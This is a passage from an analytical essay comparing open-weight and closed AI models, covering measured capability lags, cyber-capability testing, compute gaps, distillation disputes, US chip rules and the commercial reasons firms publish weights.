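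Random assignment makes this the cleanest of the four designs, but the test is small because participants in a group influenced each other, so the evidence comes from a few groups rather than 733 independent people. Boudreau and Lakhani warned that early disclosure would not always produce better solutions, and thought the trade-off between reuse and effort was the more general finding. The rules were also compulsory, so the loss of effort fits Bostrom's worry about required publication better than the case of a developer that chooses to publish. Both rules ended in disclosure, so the contest tested the timing of disclosure but not the effect of permanent secrecy.

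### Total progress and the lead over a rival

In three of the four studies, restricting access to knowledge reduced later work by others, and in the contest, early access improved the results. This is good evidence that openness can speed up a field, but the studies seldom measured whether it helps one side stay ahead.

A study that counts everyone's later work estimates roughly *a* + *b*, where *a* is the publisher's yearly gain from openness and *b* is the rival's. The change in the publisher's lead depends on *a* − *b*, so a government cannot work it out from the total alone. If the total gain is 5 units a year, the lead shrinks by 1 unit a year when the rival gets 3 of them and widens by 1 when the publisher does.

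Gross came closest to measuring *a*, because he studied how American secrecy affected invention recorded in American patents. To estimate *b*, he would have needed to know what German and Japanese engineers could have done with the sealed inventions. Engineers without the necessary factories or materials might have gained little from a published patent, in which case the United States gave up follow-on invention for almost no military benefit, but publishing even one useful radar patent could have led to deaths.

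Williams counted papers and tests produced by anyone, and the researchers who lost the most were not necessarily Celera's competitors. The restrictions could have slowed genetics and still benefited Celera, which could charge for its lead only because it controlled the data. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, the groups never competed, so no group could lose by helping another.

None of the studies isolates the effect of pooling either. The Human Genome Project pooled its work, published it and had public money. A modified contest could separate pooling from publishing if organisers let some teams share work only among themselves, made others publish to every team, and gave the prize to the best team instead of the best individual. It would measure *a* and *b* directly, at least for programmers over a few weeks.

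The First World War study gives the best hint of how isolation affects a country's lead, although it pools scientists from both camps. Isolation slowed scientists most if their field had depended on the enemy's best research, which usually meant that their own country was behind. American biochemists, for example, were learning from Germany when the war cut them off. Scientists who could rely on leading work at home were slowed less. This suggests that isolation slows followers more than leaders, so a country well ahead in a field may protect its lead by ending the exchange, even if its own scientists also make slower progress.

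## How far open AI models trail closed ones

The economists could seldom measure a leader's advantage over a rival. This is easier in AI because testers can give open and closed models the same problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Closed models are ahead, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

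No open-weight model has held sole first place on this index since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came closest in July 2024, with 129 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. The difference was not statistically significant, so Epoch AI treated the two models as tied. OpenAI's o1-mini ended the tie seven weeks later.

### Open weights and fully open models

Developers release models on very different terms.

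| Kind of model | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Open weights, unrestricted | Weights, for almost any use | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open weights, restricted | Weights, with limits on use | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
| Open weights, non-commercial | Weights, but not for business | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) |
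| Closed, available as a service | Answers from the developer's computers | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Closed, unreleased | Nothing | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) |

Anyone with a model's weights can run it privately, adapt it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. But without the training data, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check whether the model was trained on the test questions.

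Nearly all measurements of the gap concern open-weight models, so they test only partial openness. Fully open models are rarer and usually weaker. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released with its data and code in November 2024, scored 100 on the ECI when the best closed model scored 137. It was a small model built to show that computers in many places could train one together, so its score is weak evidence of how much full openness reduces capability.

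A model can also go from closed to open. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was closed for its first weeks.

### How researchers compute the lag

To find an open model's lag, researchers look back for the date when closed models moved past its score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI later scored it at 151.0. These were the closed models that had taken the lead in the preceding months:

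| Release date | Closed model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first to beat Kimi K2.6's score. It came out 153 days earlier, which makes the lag five months.

However, the scores have margins of error. The 90 per cent interval runs from 149.4 to 152.6 for Kimi K2.6 and from 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. If overlapping intervals count as a tie, the first closed model ahead of Kimi K2.6 was GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag falls to 130 days, or 4.3 months.

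For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used a more careful version of this rule. It repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier closed leader if it beat that leader in at least 5 per cent of these trials. It did this for each day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results.

Averaging over days matters because a lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. An estimate made on release day therefore understates the average lag.

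### The measurements so far

| Source | What it covers | Lag | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 ECI points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 ECI points |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 31 points on another index |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | 45 points on another index |

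The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that closed models pulled further ahead. The 90 per cent interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch also calculated that estimate differently, by comparing the dates when each side reached the same score instead of averaging over days.

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time, and did not count near misses as ties. The gaps he found on release day show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days that November. Llama's 71-day gap shows how much the choice of index and the treatment of ties matter, since Epoch rated the same model equal to the leader.

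Open models lagged much further behind in the first years of the competition. By Epoch's count, no open-weight model matched GPT-4 for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 did so in May 2024.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Since September 2024, the best closed models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of

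8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months,

yet Epoch's estimate for early 2026 was four.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. When its researchers required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The remaining month or so probably comes from the uneven pace of releases. The trend is a straight line, but the best closed score rises in jumps. When GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, that score rose by 2.3 points, about two months' progress on the trend. The gap in points widened by the same amount, but the lag in months did not change, because the release did not affect the date when closed models had passed the best open one.

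The best closed score also rose by 8.3 points in the five months between GPT-5 Pro in October and GPT-5.4 Pro in March, when the trend would have predicted fewer than 6. The best closed score had therefore been 8 points lower more recently than the trend suggests.

Kimi K2.6 shows both effects. On its release day it was 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or 6.5 months at the trend rate. Measured by actual dates, the lag was five months, or 4.3 if ties count. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "four months" could easily underestimate how much better the leading models were.

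### Larger gaps in some skills

A single index hides large differences between skills. Cyber security has received the most attention because a model that can find software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on such tasks since 2023, and a closed model has always led.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a particular flaw. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

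AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack alone. One simulated company network had about 20 computers. Breaking through it required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a specific hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan through.

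GLM-5.2's lag in June 2026 thus depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| ECI, without counting ties | 6.9 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

The first figure comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the third follows from Epoch's scores and release dates.

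Later results also show open models trailing closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a version of the ECI built only from cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

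NIST, a US government agency, found an even larger gap on the hardest cyber tasks. It asked models to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and counted how often an exploit let an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 succeeded in none. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, had judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in cyber at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

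A score of zero is not enough to estimate how far an open model lags, because several generations of closed models might also have scored zero. But it does show that an open model can be a few months behind on average and still completely lack the most dangerous ability.

That can change within one release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) described tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published about five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, matched the closed model. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July, while open-weight models had become more capable.

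### What the figures leave out

Public comparisons leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, noted that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Even if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, they added, that was only 114 days before Claude Fable 5 reached the public. Open developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays matters:

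true lag = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

If closed developers hold a model for four months and open ones for one, a measured lag of three months is really six.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, for example by training it on thousands of similar exercises. Epoch AI reported evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. It suggested that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models.

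Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, may score higher on their selection of benchmarks than Claude Fable 5, one of the best closed models of that summer. The firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

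Reliability is one such difference. A model that succeeds half the time may do well on a benchmark but be of little use to somebody who has to check every answer. A reader's comment on *how far behind are open models* quotes measurements by METR, an organisation that times how long people need for tasks that AI models can do. Moonshot's November 2025 model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes. This put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older, although Moonshot's model scored 4 points higher on the ECI.

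Some omissions make open models look worse than they are. Epoch AI cannot score a model until enough benchmark results exist, and in October 2025 it thought the latest gap looked too large because several promising open-weight models were still missing. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The lag in ability also doesn't reflect differences in price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A company that needs only that level of ability may prefer the open model even if a much better closed one exists. But the biggest open-weight models need expensive computers, and people who want a model that fits on a consumer graphics card have had to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched frontier performance up to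 a year after it first appeared.

### How long catching up takes

Because the lag only looks backward, it can differ widely from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3, with an ECI score of 144.8. Closed models had passed that score on 16 April, so the lag was less than four months. But no open-weight model matched GPT-5's score of 150 until April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 had raised the score that open models needed to match, but this did not affect the lag, which was measured from the date closed models passed Qwen3's score.

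Forecasting the catch-up time requires a guess about the follower's future speed:

catch-up time = gap / follower's yearly progress.

Recent history is a poor guide to how fast open-weight models will improve. The best open-weight score rose by 3.4 points between July 2025 and January 2026, or about 7 a year, and then by 9.1 points by the end of July 2026, or about 18 a year. Open-weight models would take 14 months to match a closed model's score 8 points higher at the slower rate, and five months at the faster one.

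Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. By their account, this time has roughly halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era of AI agents.

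Three eras are too few to establish such a trend, and the result depends on which model is used to mark the start of each era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the current era, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the wait fell by less than a third. In both cases, newer closed models had already taken the lead by the time open models caught up.

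Catch-up time is the more useful measure for anyone preparing for a dangerous ability to spread. It runs from when a closed model first has the ability to when anyone can download a model that has it. An open model can also cause trouble while it still trails the leader. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind in cyber skills, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

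## Why closed AI laboratories lead and open ones stay close

The laboratories with the best models keep them closed, but they also have far more compute than most developers of open-weight models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), in which Anson Ho asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments.

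### Three ways to offset a tenfold gap

A developer short of compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho pointed out that none of these narrows the gap unless it helps that developer more than the leaders. If both sides halve the compute that training requires, a leader with ten times as much compute can still do ten times as much training.

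DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has shown that a company with limited compute can invent important methods. One of its techniques reduces the memory a model needs while running, and another makes part of the training cheaper. Limited compute may even encourage bold experiments, because small training runs cost less when they fail. But developers need a lot of compute to check whether a method works at large scale, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as models grow. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern Transformer-based models, the first reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size.

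The leading laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho expected the richer laboratories, if anything, to invent faster.

Copying an AI system takes fewer resources than inventing one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design. The copy scored 80 on one measure of accuracy, against 90 for the original. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

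Even if a developer learns a method immediately, it needs a new training run to use it. If the run takes three months, the leaders have three months to move further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying did not spare them most of the research. The leaders can also copy other developers, especially those that publish their methods.

Ho thought distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, was the most promising of the three. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly because of distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was probably much smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time.

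Smaller models lose more in distillation. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Ho guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. He concluded that compute matters most and that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though he did not rule out a breakthrough and called his evidence limited.

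Even so, a large gap in compute can mean a short lag if the leaders are growing quickly. If a developer's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its efficiency, then

lag in years = log(leader's effective compute / follower's effective compute) / log(leader's yearly growth factor).

If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth as much is 12 months behind. If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, the leader's advantage falls from 10 times to 2.5 times, and the lag falls to 4.8 months. If the leader's compute grew only fivefold a year, the lag with distillation would be 6.8 months. These growth rates and savings are assumptions, but the resulting lags are close to those researchers have measured. A follower with less compute could therefore stay a few months behind without gaining anything from publishing its own work.

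Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced three months after Ho's analysis, suggests that followers can gain more from their own engineering than he expected. Moonshot reported that K3 turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. The leaders were improving too, so this figure does not show how much the gap narrowed.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the Allen Institute, discussed the release in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought Chinese developers could devote more of their compute to training because they had fewer customers to serve. They also spent less on looking for the next big advance, which costs more than catching up.

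### How much distillation explains

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects questions and sends them to it. The developer keeps the best answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to reproduce them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The developer's model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts.

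In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text) in total, with MiniMax collecting most of them. Olmo 3's developers had fine-tuned it on about 20 billion, so that many tokens could make a real difference.

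In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

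Chinese officials had already defended distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They called it a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. The American official added that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

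Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

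Lambert disagreed almost completely with the agencies about Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, he thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect on it, because Moonshot announced K3 only about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but it would have had little time to build on them.

Lambert also argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. Another model's answers can help a model get started in an unfamiliar field, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts, which uses most of the compute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agreed that the biggest gains come from reinforcement learning. He suspected that Chinese laboratories use distillation mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write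 examples. If so, a complete block on distillation would raise their costs but not stop them.

The agencies inferred distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, neither of which measures how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, and the agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish. Lambert has no access to Moonshot's training records either, and he is a committed advocate of open models.

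The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it, though it is only one anonymous account of one model. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but delayed it. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model about a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

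Distillation is a kind of spillover that can happen even when a developer publishes nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, but a rival may learn something from every answer they sell. As with espionage, they get no help from outside critics in return, but they are paid for the answers. They could stop most of the spillover by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers, but they would then lose much of that income.

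### The November 2026 chip rule

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

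The limit is 12 million on the department's scale of total processing performance, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several data centres that operate as one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on.

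Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts date from the first week of the rule, and companies that want it relaxed have reason to emphasise the damage.

A longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. The lag keeps growing between releases, so

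average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases.

Going from six months to twelve would add three months, but the lag of open-weight models as a group would grow by less if other developers released strong models in between.

The rule took effect just as American companies were getting better at blocking distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell how much each measure contributed. They could compare companies that relied heavily on rented chips with those that owned enough of their own, since the rule should mainly slow the first group.

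### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

In the Cold War, Western computer companies published far more than their Soviet rivals. In AI, the leading American companies keep their best models closed, while companies in China, a much more secretive state, give theirs away. It helps explain this reversal that a government can be secretive about its own affairs while its companies publish for commercial reasons.

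Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories want to build the best models possible, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese laboratories published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from customers around San Francisco. An American company may hesitate to send its data to an unfamiliar Chinese firm, but it can download the weights and run the model on its own computers.

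The approach has won them users. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's rankings overstate their share of the whole market because, as Ho noted, most Claude users do not go through it. OpenAI and Anthropic had more to lose by giving their models away, because they were preparing to go public at valuations that depended on the best models remaining scarce.

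The Chinese government publicly backed open source later, in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping committed the country's AI industry to it in a speech at the World AI Conference. Lambert knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. He thought the government hoped to spread Chinese AI first and profit from it afterwards, as it had with cars and solar panels, and that it did not yet consider the models dangerous enough to withhold.

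Chinese openness also has limits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases from various countries included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Moonshot also requires companies that sell access to K3 to get a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

Leaders can learn from what followers publish. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its own model. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Moonshot's publication adds *b* to its rivals' progress. But *b* should be small for a leader that already knows most of what the follower has discovered, and larger for other followers. A follower that publishes therefore loses little ground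 to OpenAI but may lose more to Alibaba.

### Publishing as a follower's strategy

Meta's choices only roughly fit the idea that companies publish when they are behind and stop when they catch up. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open AI, partly because outside developers would improve Meta's models. In spring 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which began to close its gap with the leaders. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that it was also Meta's first model without open weights.

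By July, Lambert ranked Meta behind both Moonshot and Z.ai, whose best models had open weights or soon would. In August, Meta released a family of small open models for laptops and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg presented this as a challenge to the Chinese open models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

But a company near the front may still publish its models if it earns its money elsewhere. Meta, which earned most of its money from advertising, published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when the model was level with the best closed one. A free model that outsiders improved could help Meta's other products. Economists call products that people use together complements, and a company that sells one can gain by making the other cheap. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists this among the reasons companies support open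 models.

Amazon's Ergo, released with open weights on 1 December 2026, looks like such a complement. Amazon (2026) explained that customers wanted to adapt the model and run it on their own hardware. Amazon also offers Ergo through its cloud service. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that an experimental fast version runs on Amazon's own chips. Amazon was also behind Anthropic. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65, against 85 for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 and 59 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

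Alibaba has usually published most of its Qwen models but kept the largest for its cloud customers, even though those trailed the American leaders. Ho thought in April 2026 that the company was becoming more closed. But then, the weekend after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The timing suggests that a domestic rival influenced Alibaba more than its distance from the frontier did. Baidu, another Chinese company, had abandoned its commitment to closed models a year earlier, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

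Publishing the best model seems to appeal most to companies that need customers or make their money from something other than the model. Being behind does not always lead a company to publish. In July 2026, Lambert ranked Google below Moonshot and Z.ai, but Google kept its main Gemini models closed. It already had billions of users and did not need to give models away to be noticed. The leaders also publish some of their weaker models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025.

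These choices make direct comparisons between open and closed models misleading. If ten companies progressed equally fast on average, and each closed its model whenever it took the lead and published it otherwise, the leading model would always be closed, even though closing it had made no company faster. Part of the gap between open and closed models may arise because success can lead a company to close its models.

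### BLOOM, Apertus and the coalition claim

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon each publish their models but build them with their own staff and money, without pooling work with partners. Their record is therefore evidence about publication and only slight evidence about coalitions. Only a few groups have pooled people and compute to train a large model in the open.

The best known is BigScience, which released the model BLOOM in July 2022. The American company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries, most of them volunteers. They trained the model on a French public supercomputer, using 384 chips for about three and a half months. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Both groups published their models' weights and code and documented the training data in detail.

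For models of this type, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and processed about 366 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The larger version of Apertus had 70 billion parameters and processed 15 trillion tokens. The figures below for GPT-3, PaLM, BLOOM and Apertus are calculated from parameters and tokens in the same way, and those for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are Epoch's estimates.

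| Model | Builder | Released | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| **BLOOM** | BigScience | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ (a guess) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| **Apertus** | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training BLOOM took only slightly more compute than training GPT-3 had two years earlier, and less than a sixth as much as training PaLM. BLOOM trailed in English by a wide margin behind the best closed models of 2022. That comparison is a little unfair, because its builders trained it on 46 languages and wanted researchers everywhere to be able to study it.

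Apertus was roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 and well behind GPT-5, which had come out less than a month before. Compute cannot fully explain the gap, because DeepSeek had trained R1 eight months earlier with less compute, and R1 was much better than Apertus at mathematics and reasoning. R1's design was more efficient, and DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and may have used American models' outputs. The Swiss team trained Apertus on more than 1,000 languages and left out the content of websites that had asked AI developers not to use it.

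The two models neither support nor refute the claim that an open coalition outpaces a secretive rival. BLOOM's builders had much less compute than Google, and the builders of both models put transparency and language coverage ahead of the highest score. Testing the claim would require a consortium with the same goal as a leading company and a similar budget.

Chinese companies come closer to a coalition in one respect. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes many of them building on one another's published innovations, often with close ties to universities. In Silicon Valley, by contrast, Lambert describes researchers informally trading their employers' secrets with friends. He believes the Chinese approach spreads good methods faster but allows that it might make no difference in the long run.

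The Gated Delta Network, a design that lets a model process long texts with less computation, spread through publication. Researchers published it in late 2024, building on earlier academic work, and by mid-2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were using related designs in their largest models. The spread was fast, but it was not limited to China. The American company Nvidia adopted a similar approach, and closed laboratories could read the same papers.

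### How to test openness at equal compute

Closed laboratories benefit from openness because they read what the open ones publish. If publication speeds everyone up equally, comparing an open laboratory such as Moonshot with a closed one such as Anthropic will show no effect of openness, however large the benefit. A fair test would compare groups that cannot see each other's work.

A public funder could run an experiment to test whether openness speeds up progress at equal compute. It could recruit 40 similar teams, give each the same compute and starting model, and divide them at random into eight isolated groups of five. Teams in four of the groups would publish their methods and weights each month, while the rest would keep theirs secret until the end. No team could use outside models, which would rule out distillation from the leaders. If the publishing groups improved more on tests that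 nobody had seen, openness would have sped up progress.

This would measure how fast the field advances. To measure how publishing affects one team's lead, the funder could add groups in which only one team publishes and the other four can read its work but keep their own secret.

The experiment would be expensive, and methods that work on small models may not work on large ones. Researchers could learn something from companies that switched between open and closed models, such as Meta, Baidu and Alibaba, by estimating how much capability each got from a given amount of compute before and after switching. But these companies often switched because their competitive position had changed, and closed developers seldom disclose their training compute. Differences in release dates also complicate comparisons between developers. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed a tenth of o1's compute, but its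 developers already knew that a reasoning model could work.

Holding compute equal would also hide one way openness might slow progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued after K3's release that open-weight models reduce the profits of closed laboratories, leaving them less money to invest in the next generation. Lambert agreed that this could happen but thought the effect too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the most valuable companies. The two companies' financial accounts could help settle the matter. If Ball is right, they should have to cut prices in markets where a strong open-weight model becomes available, and later cut their spending on compute.

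## How allied states could organise AI development together

American companies build the best closed AI models, but the machines that print their most advanced chips come from the Netherlands. Most allied governments have no frontier developer at home and can use the best models only as long as American companies and officials let them. The United States and its allies could therefore both gain from working together, and five kinds of arrangement are under discussion.

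| Proposal | What members would pool | What outsiders would not get | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
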